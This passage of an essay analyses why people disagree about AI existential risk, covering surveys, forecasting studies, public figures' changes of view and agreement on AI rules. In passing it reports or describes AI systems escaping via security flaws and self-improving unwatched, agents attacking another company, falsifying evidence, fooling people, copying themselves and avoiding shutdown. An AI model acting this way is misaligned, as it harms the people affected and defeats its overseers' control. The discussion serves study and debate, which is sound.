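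LeCun and Yampolskiy's supposed disagreement about a fact is closer to a disagreement about evidence. They could agree on the whole history of technology and still disagree about whether it is a guide to superintelligence, which is again the problem of choosing a reference class.

### Clashes that the method cannot detect

None of the five types covers a dispute over what counts as evidence, so when one guest rejects another's kind of argument, the models have to classify the dispute as one of the five anyway. In the researchers' comparison of Andreessen with Yudkowsky, Andreessen said that arguments about extinction make no testable predictions, so they are closer to religion than to science. Yudkowsky described how an AI might escape by finding security flaws, reaching the internet from the computers on which a company is training it, and improving itself where nobody is watching. The models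 recorded two roots, a factual one about whether such arguments are testable and a causal one about whether they contradict themselves. Koçak, Puranam and Truong comment that the two men partly disagree about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence, but in the totals this appears as a disagreement about facts.

The researchers acknowledge this limitation. In a few cases a model invented its own label, such as "epistemic", and they moved most of the disputes about what evidence can justify into the values category. So the 11.1% for values may include some of these disputes, and the 19.0% for facts probably does too. Their catalog of arguments roughly indicates how common these disputes are. They grouped the arguments about existential risk under five questions and described one group, on whether precaution is premature or overdue, as involving "different evidentiary standards". That group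 makes up about 15% of the catalog, though some of its arguments are about which risks deserve attention first. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that values divide the two sides on existential risk, but very little evidence against the view that standards of evidence do.

It also concerns how dangerous AI is more than what governments should do about it. The guests reached 157 conclusions about regulation and governance, but the researchers did not compare those in pairs. A conclusion about danger can rest entirely on premises about the world, whereas a conclusion about what Congress should do also needs a premise about what is worth doing or who has the right to do it. For example, in the jobs debate, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs, and Dalio called for treating this as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements were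 causal: whether everyone will share the gains, and whether the job losses will correct themselves. The other two were about values, including whether a change that helps people on average but harms many of them calls for urgent action. The researchers consider this pair unusual. It may be more typical of arguments about policy, where people also have to decide who may impose a risk on whom.

The choice of podcast probably affects the results too. One host picked the guests, and the researchers note that the conversations tend to focus on scientific and technological arguments. Guests may also leave their values unstated because they think everyone shares them. About 43% of the value premises in the study were unstated, compared with 9% of the factual ones. The models tried to fill these in, but they may well have supplied values that nobody would dispute. The adversarial collaboration between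 concerned and skeptical forecasters reduces this worry, because it also found little moral conflict even though its participants had months to bring out hidden values.

Finally, the study covers only what people said, so it can't be used to determine whether their stated reasons were sincere. If Andreessen's investments led him to his view of AI, he would still have defended it on the podcast with premises about science and evidence.

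### Whether skeptics have heard the arguments

The researchers cataloged the causal arguments about extinction and found that optimists and pessimists largely disagreed about what kind of thing AI is. Twelve guests gave the most common pessimistic argument, that a superintelligence would pursue goals of its own that leave no place for people. Some optimists answered that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that animals evolved.

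*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found the same division in a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

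Field takes the clusters to be two worldviews. A single disagreement about the future could also produce most of the pattern through ordinary inference. For example, anyone who thinks AI will have no goals has good reason to think it won't resist being turned off.

The survey also asked experts how well they knew the basic ideas of AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Only 21% said they knew this theory well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. Experts who knew less about these ideas worried less, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with its premises.

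The evidence that this is the main cause is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. And about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship program in the field. Because they both know the terms and worry, they would produce some correlation even if knowledge had no effect on anyone else. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the disputes would be much easier to resolve than any of the five explanations implies, because the skeptics would only need to read more.

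Respondents could also accept the idea without knowing the term. About half (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, which is a large part of what "instrumental convergence" means, although most of them did not know the term.

Field ran a small experiment that bears more directly on the question. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a short text chosen at random. Some read an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who worries about AI, and others read an older essay on dangerous technologies or a vivid scenario of the near future. A comparison group read a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on people's views. But only 87 people completed the experiment, so it could have missed a modest effect, and longer study might change views more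 than five minutes of reading.

Unfamiliarity also can't explain the views of the best-known skeptics. LeCun has debated the danger in public for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor have responded at length to the arguments for it. Unfamiliarity may explain more of the skepticism among ordinary engineers and academics, but the survey is weak evidence of how many of them think this way. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

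Skeptics could make a similar charge in return, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. But 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who think the risks are overstated must still see them as a reason for concern.

### The divide between safety and ethics research

The AI ethics camp and people who fear extinction from AI disagree partly about priorities, because attention and money spent on one problem are not available for the other. Two studies of published research show little connection between the two fields.

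Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify the papers as safety, ethics or a mixture, then mapped who had written papers with whom. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same kind. The few links between the fields ran through a small number of people, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

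Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They may be right, but a map of co-authors can't show why people don't write together, or whether they read or cite each other. The 58% figure is also less striking than it sounds, because it fell only to 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, so more people know something about both subjects than the pattern of collaboration suggests.

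Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers say. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They describe four ways of dealing with the divide:

- Disengagement, or ignoring the other field's positions (95.4% of the papers they scored).
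- Coexistence, or placing the other field's concerns next to one's own without discussing the tension (72 papers).
- Critical bridging, or working on a shared problem while being open about the disagreements (59 papers).
- Radical confrontation, or trying to discredit the other side (32 papers).

The 95.4% figure counts papers that do not discuss the other field, and most papers have no reason to, so it doesn't show that the two fields have stopped listening to each other. An engineer who writes about making a robot's vision more reliable isn't snubbing anyone by leaving out facial recognition and the police. Open hostility is surprisingly rare, given how the two camps talk about each other in public. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.5% of them were.

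The two fields also share many problems, including how AI systems reach their decisions, how to teach them human values and how to regulate them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another model to record the positions of the 163 more engaged papers on particular risks and remedies. The papers endorsed the concern or remedy in 71% of cases, endorsed it with conditions in 26% and contested it in only 1.4%. By this count, researchers in both fields mostly recognize each other's concerns as reasons, although nobody independently checked the model's coding.

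In around three quarters of the engaged papers from each field, researchers also worried that the standard tests of AI systems may not prove what people take them to prove. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting the word "not". Since both groups make the same criticism of the same kind of evidence, they share at least part of a standard of justification.

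Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether the remaining tension has more to do with the disciplines researchers trained in than with their values. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, offer some evidence that it does. They surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers from different disciplines gave similar severity ratings to four risks, including human extinction, but differed over how to study such risks. Those who study AI's social effects preferred research on human subjects to automated tests by a wider margin than technical researchers did. One technical researcher suspected that interviews are easier to manipulate than numbers, while a social researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale don't see how much they can learn from ten people.

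The podcast study has no category for this kind of clash, but the clash is mild. For serious risks that already exist, Bo and colleagues' estimates imply that technical researchers also rated research on people as more useful than automated tests, though by a smaller margin. Several of them criticized the tests their own field relies on. Most of the participants came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so they may get along better than their colleagues. Still, the two fields could settle part of the disagreement by using both methods to predict how often a new chatbot will harm its users, and then counting the cases.

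## Whether argument and evidence change minds

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly recognize each other's concerns as reasons, but people can recognize a reason without changing their minds. Testing whether reasons change minds in these disputes requires comparing what people believed before and after they encountered a new argument or fact.

The most convincing case of evidence changing a mind would be someone who said in advance what would change their view, changed it when that happened, and lost money or friends as a result. Suppose an investor in AI companies had written in 2025 that they would favor limits on AI if one company's agents ever attacked another company unprompted. If the investor then came out for limits after the attack on Hugging Face, the evidence would be the best explanation for the change. Few real cases are that clear. Most people never say what would change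 their minds, so others have to rely on the reasons they give afterward, which may not be the real ones. People who keep their views may also be reasoning well, if they think the new fact was equally likely whether their view was right or wrong.

### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk to argue about it. The first time was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of deliberation. Neither group persuaded the other to change its long-term estimates much, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the tournament covered many kinds of disaster, so participants may not have had time to master the other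 side's case about AI.

The adversarial collaboration between concerned and skeptical forecasters was meant to correct for that. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023, when AI was far weaker than it is now, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

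The median concerned forecaster initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and ended at 20%. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two sides' odds changed by similar proportions, falling by a quarter for the concerned group and rising by a fifth for the skeptics. The skeptics look stubborn only when the changes are measured in percentage points, where nearly all the movement was on the concerned side. Neither change is large, and many participants did not attribute theirs to arguments they heard during the project.

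Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the two sides stayed so far apart. One was that they had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader of their post on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first claim in the concerned group's own summary, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. If the skeptics missed this claim, they missed something important, because it makes survival the outcome that needs explaining.

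The groups' different expectations about what would happen by 2030 accounted for little of the gap. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of forecasters were 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. The two groups were also mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI would produce lethal technologies or visibly seek power. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned without changing the skeptics' views.

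Five percent is less discouraging than it sounds. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several answers together might close much more of the gap, but the researchers did not measure how the answers were related, so nobody can simply add the effects.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the medians were 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned). Asked about the next thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being, or extinction. They differed over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future,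 with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The skeptics did not think AI was safe, and many of them found their own estimates worryingly high. But the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm than the question about 2100, so the longer period does not fully explain why the groups' answers were closer.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview, and the researchers found signs of it in the skeptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments. Another reader suggested a simpler cause. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts more of the same can point to the past. The concerned would then use long arguments because their position requires them, whatever they think of such arguments in general. Testing this would require asking both groups about another subject, one where past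 experience supports the concerned group's view.

The study probably understates how much argument can change people's minds. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which left out people with views in between. And since both groups' forecasts depended partly on whether their peers changed their minds, a participant might have thought an argument was good and still kept the same forecast.

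### How the forecasts turned out

The participants' forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for a long time, but many forecasts about AI's progress already can be. A September 2025 follow-up to the tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated that progress. According to the Field Guide, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This weakens the argument that the concerned must have a poor case if it fails to persuade people chosen for an excellent forecasting record, which came largely from other subjects.

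In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

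| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
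| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, but Todd still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and a different choice would look less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents somewhat underestimated scores on a test of simple computer tasks and underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic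 growth or employment yet.

Todd is also a small example of someone learning from mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's recent speedup would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both errors, and the later forecasts were more accurate. Todd got feedback within months and could correct the errors without joining another camp, but few questions about catastrophe offer either advantage.

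### Faster progress and greater danger

A person who was wrong about how fast AI would develop should revise their estimate of the danger only if that estimate depended on the speed. For the skeptics in the 2023 study, it apparently did. If the median skeptic had spread that 30% chance of severe harm evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. A skeptic who came to believe that AI would take over the direction of events in 2045 rather than 2450 would have to move a good part of the remaining 27.7 points into this century, or explain why an earlier arrival is less dangerous than a later one.

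Some people have gone in the other direction. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that those who predicted rapid progress "have clearly been correct", but finds that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. That is a fair question for anyone who said they would have arrived by now, but it has little bearing on the views of people who expect nothing dramatic until AI can do its own research.

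Mathematicians have seen AI's progress more closely than almost anyone, yet they disagree about what follows from it. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very shortly be far better than people at professional mathematicians' work, and that he was using his publicity to steer others into AI safety. OpenAI presumably pays well, so he may not have lost money by moving, but a Fields Medalist does not need to change fields to find work. The same reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians, and many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own research, at least for the near future. They had all seen much the same results, which were evidence of what AI could do in mathematics but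 not of whether anybody could control it.

### What an hour of argument does to newcomers

People who already have a position have usually heard the main arguments, so a study of them can miss whatever effect those arguments had the first time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard that included people new to the topic. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end.

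About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded, with seven probability ranges to choose from. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, using the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. Those who changed their answer were mostly people who had known less about the subject.

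| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

This is roughly what one should expect if arguments work, since a good argument gives someone a reason to change their estimate only if they haven't already taken it into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. Ten experts, two of whom changed their estimates, are too few to test these explanations.

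The study does not show that the newcomers were right to change their minds. It had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker helped to write up the results. Some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares report that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of genuine updating, but a skilled salesman would produce the same pattern. The newcomers gained the most confidence, and they had heard only one advocate, for about an hour. A careful person might have wanted to hear an equally able opponent before becoming more confident.

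The content of an argument seems to matter more than its wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports experiments in which describing AI in human terms had a negligible immediate effect on readers' views, while texts explicitly about AI's risks shifted them within a single session. Field's earlier experiment with 87 people found no significant effect from similar texts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither result shows how long it lasts. A deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens questions experts from several camps and then discusses the subject for a day or more, would be a better test than a lecture or a short text. If people from different parties moved toward the same view after a balanced discussion, neither a speaker's skill nor party loyalty could easily explain the change.

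### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

Patel says that debates with other people contributed to this, and gives two further kinds of evidence. The first is that AI already speeds up its own development. Patel cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and Anthropic's own report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. The second is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

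The argument from mathematics depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI is good at proofs but has shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures gives them only part of it. AI companies mainly want models that score better, and a machine that tries thousands of ideas and measures each one can produce such models without a deep new theory.

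Patel, a podcaster, still thinks that models lack a basic ability to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that a model that can solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. But he no longer believes that AI must overcome this weakness before it can automate AI research. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in defining what to measure so that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on.

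Evidence is a more likely cause of this change than Patel's social circle or an interest in attention, though he had not said in advance what would change his mind. The November essay relies mostly on evidence that a stranger can look up and dispute, and within two weeks Patel was answering people who had disputed it. His social circle may also have influenced him. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes Patel on someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and would not say why. Confidence like that may spread among friends whether or not it is justified. An interest in attention could explain why a podcaster makes startling forecasts, but it doesn't easily explain this change, because Patel had the same interest a year ago, when he was arguing that AI's limits were more serious than many people thought.

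Patel's worry about danger is based on what AI agents did during the summer, not on mathematics. In October he called an AI takeover "very plausible" if future systems are as willing as present ones to falsify evidence, fool people and attack institutions that affect their scores.

### Altman's several positions

In 2023 Altman signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and told the Senate he favored regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was saying progress would be gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he said it might be time to slow down, as The New York Times recounts.

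AI's growing ability cannot by itself explain why Altman was calmer in 2025 than in 2023, because models had improved a great deal in between. Two years of wide use without a disaster may have reassured him, but his interests had also changed, since the new administration in Washington disliked AI regulation. In 2026, evidence and interest again supported the same position. The attack was good evidence that agents can do serious harm nobody asked for, and because the agents were OpenAI's, the company also had a strong reason to look responsible.

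Some statements that look like reversals are compatible. In September, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman warned that humanity could lose control of AI and that one company or person could use it to dominate everyone else. In October he told Politico that the world should accept some bad consequences in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He called it unacceptable for a single San Francisco laboratory to hold the technology and hand out its benefits, as Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026) reports. At the end of November, he asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Someone who wants AI to develop slowly and be available to everyone could hold all of these views. That position also suits Altman's company, which competes with Anthropic and sells to the general public.

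What Altman gives up is better evidence of his beliefs than what he says. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. That must take some time, although outsiders can't see how much. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, jokes that somebody in Altman's position could do something about it. Anthropic had announced the delay to its next model a few hours before Altman's statement. If OpenAI put off a model while a rival went ahead, it would be much harder to doubt that Altman believed what he said.

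### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

Narayanan and Kapoor have come closer than Patel or Altman to naming a crux in advance. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and that September they admitted that AI capable of improving itself would count against their thesis that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan (2026) repeated the condition to a conference of machine learning researchers in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the thesis was correct unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern.

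The condition has not been met, but their emphasis has changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that they take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think slow-moving people and organizations will limit how fast society changes. The past year's evidence supports that combination fairly well, since AI improved faster than most people expected and the economy changed little.

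Conceding minor parts of a theory can be a response to evidence, but it is also a common way to protect the main claim. It is more likely to be a response to evidence if the theory's proponents also put the main claim at risk, which Narayanan and his colleagues have partly done. They have started a nonprofit called STABL, which will measure AI's benefits and harms and test whether agents can do open-ended research, where no automatic check can tell a good result from a bad one. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve. However, Narayanan also argued in July that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, the group's main claim could still hold even if a model built its own successor. To make the claim fully testable, they would have to say what change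 outside the laboratory, and by what date, would prove them wrong.

They have an interest too, because a new organization needs its own position, and one that takes something from both camps may appeal to more donors. But they moved toward their opponents on the very point those opponents had been pressing, which is at least what one would expect to see if the argument had worked. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had told Alexander that recursive self-improvement was not their crux. Now they and Patel are arguing over nearly the same question, whether AI research consists mostly of problems with checkable answers. Patel thinks it does, while Kapoor and his colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on such problems and on open-ended ones. They still disagree, but experiments can now provide evidence on the question.

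Two other researchers have narrowed their disagreement in a similar way. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, and got less of a debate than he had expected. They agreed that their main crux was whether AI could improve itself enormously using a fixed supply of computers and data. Erdil put the chance that this would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would take Erdil to 50%, whereas a factor of 208 separated the two groups in the 2023 study. Both men also thought that America should stop antagonizing China if a treaty might be necessary. Neither converted the other, and Erdil still thought it was too early for a pause.

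### People who did not move

Huang, Sacks, Andreessen and Trump all opposed new limits on AI before September 2026 and went on opposing them afterward. Self-interest is one possible explanation, since Huang sells the chips and Andreessen invests in the companies. Another is that Huang, Sacks and Trump have argued mainly from competition with China or the costs of regulation, and an attack by rogue agents doesn't refute either argument. According to Infostart, Trump thinks the existing police and courts provide enough protection. Someone who believes that could accept every report about Hugging Face and still see no need for a new law. Calling such people unmoved by evidence would be fairer if they had first said what evidence would change their minds.

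The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of forecasts that human-level AI is near, has less to gain from a lack of regulation. Earlier in 2026, he wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that such forecasts had always been far off the mark. He had also called a 2025 prediction about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy", though Todd counts it among the few that came true. But Marcus wrote the essay before AI's most famous results in mathematics, so it can't show how he responded to them.

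Prakash Narayanan, an AI podcaster who shares a surname with the computer scientist, is the clearest example of someone whose view evidence cannot change. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira describes a debate in which Narayanan said that AI would be improving itself within a year and might already be smarter than any individual person. He nonetheless put the chance of doom by 2050 at literally zero, arguing that somebody has to pay for every data center and that the market will stop any single AI from taking over. Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face attack could change his mind. Narayanan answered that he already expected much crazier things and still ruled out human extinction.

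His argument about markets is a reason to lower the estimate, but no argument of that kind can justify an estimate of zero. Part of the dispute may be over what "doom" means. He also gave a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body and moved to silicon. Many listeners would call that doom, but he apparently does not.

The concerned can make their views just as hard to test. Today's models mostly seem to behave well, and Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how reassuring this is. Nothing could reassure a person who treats every misbehaving agent as a warning and every well-behaved one as either too weak to be informative or pretending. The concerned forecasters of 2023 avoided this problem by saying they would worry less if no evaluator had found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

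## Whether opponents can agree on rules without agreeing on reasons

Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their debate with different forecasts, but both thought that America should stop antagonizing China. Legislators often agree in this way, voting for the same bill for different reasons. If this also works for AI, governments could make rules even if the disputes continued for decades. But some agreements last only until one side is strong enough to do without them, so it matters why each side agreed.

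### Three kinds of agreement

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes the most stable kind of agreement on rules without agreement on reasons. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religions or philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each on moral grounds. One person may accept religious toleration because their faith teaches it, another because it follows from Kant's or Mill's philosophy, and a third because political values such as fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls allows that their ideas of a good life may be incommensurable, but they can still reach the same principles, much as different proofs can reach the same theorem.

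Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a bargain that lasts only while power is balanced. Two hostile states keep a treaty because each would lose too much by breaking it, and either may break it when that changes. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants could tolerate each other only on these terms, since both thought a ruler should suppress false religion. His test is whether each side would keep the agreement if that side became dominant.

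The Edict of Nantes, which gave French Protestants limited freedom of worship in 1598, failed that test. Dees argues in *Establishing Toleration* that it never really worked, because the two sides never came to trust each other. They more or less trusted the government of Henri IV, who had issued it. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, but it had been law for 87 years, and an AI law that lasted a tenth as long might be very useful.

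The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls an agreement incompletely theorized when people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on a general theory that would justify it. For example, people may agree on protecting endangered species, some because they think we owe it to nature, some because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. Sunstein notes that Rawls is more interested in the opposite case, in which people agree on abstract principles but disagree about particulars.

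Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences to deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the crime rate. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences that judges had imposed. Sunstein admits that this may have carried old prejudices into the new rules, so agreement on a rule doesn't make it a good one. He thinks the great advantage of deciding cases without settling the theory is that the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". No court has declared their deepest beliefs wrong, and they may win the next case.

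Rawls's test is about whether people would keep an agreement, while Sunstein's term is about how much theory they share. So an incompletely theorized agreement may be a mere bargain, or each side may sincerely think the rule is right.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested using Sunstein's idea for AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about AI's present effects to work with those who worry about its long-term ones. Stix and Maas suspected that people had exaggerated the gap between the two groups, but thought the groups could cooperate on particular policies even if the gap was real. They sketched four policy areas where this might work. They conceded that such agreements can be brittle, may only be stopgaps, and may rest on principles that are too vague.

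### The joint statement of November 2025

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in November 2025, has come closest to what Stix and Maas had in mind. That July, CSET held a workshop attended by Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which Larsen, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Kapoor and Narayanan revised until it represented all their views.

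By "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They agree on eleven points:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology and will spread fairly gradually.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
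4. AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centers.
8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check their systems, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
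9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The first five points are predictions and the rest are mostly policy, though the sixth also makes a claim about the state of research.

Some of this agreement was easier to reach than it looks. The second point is close to a definition, since a machine that can do everything better than people can is hardly normal, and the two groups still disagree about whether anybody will build one within ten years. The sixth point hides a disagreement about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in *AI as Normal Technology* that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will fail once AI is far more capable than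 people. Both groups oppose relying on alignment alone today, but they would disagree about what to do if alignment research made no progress.

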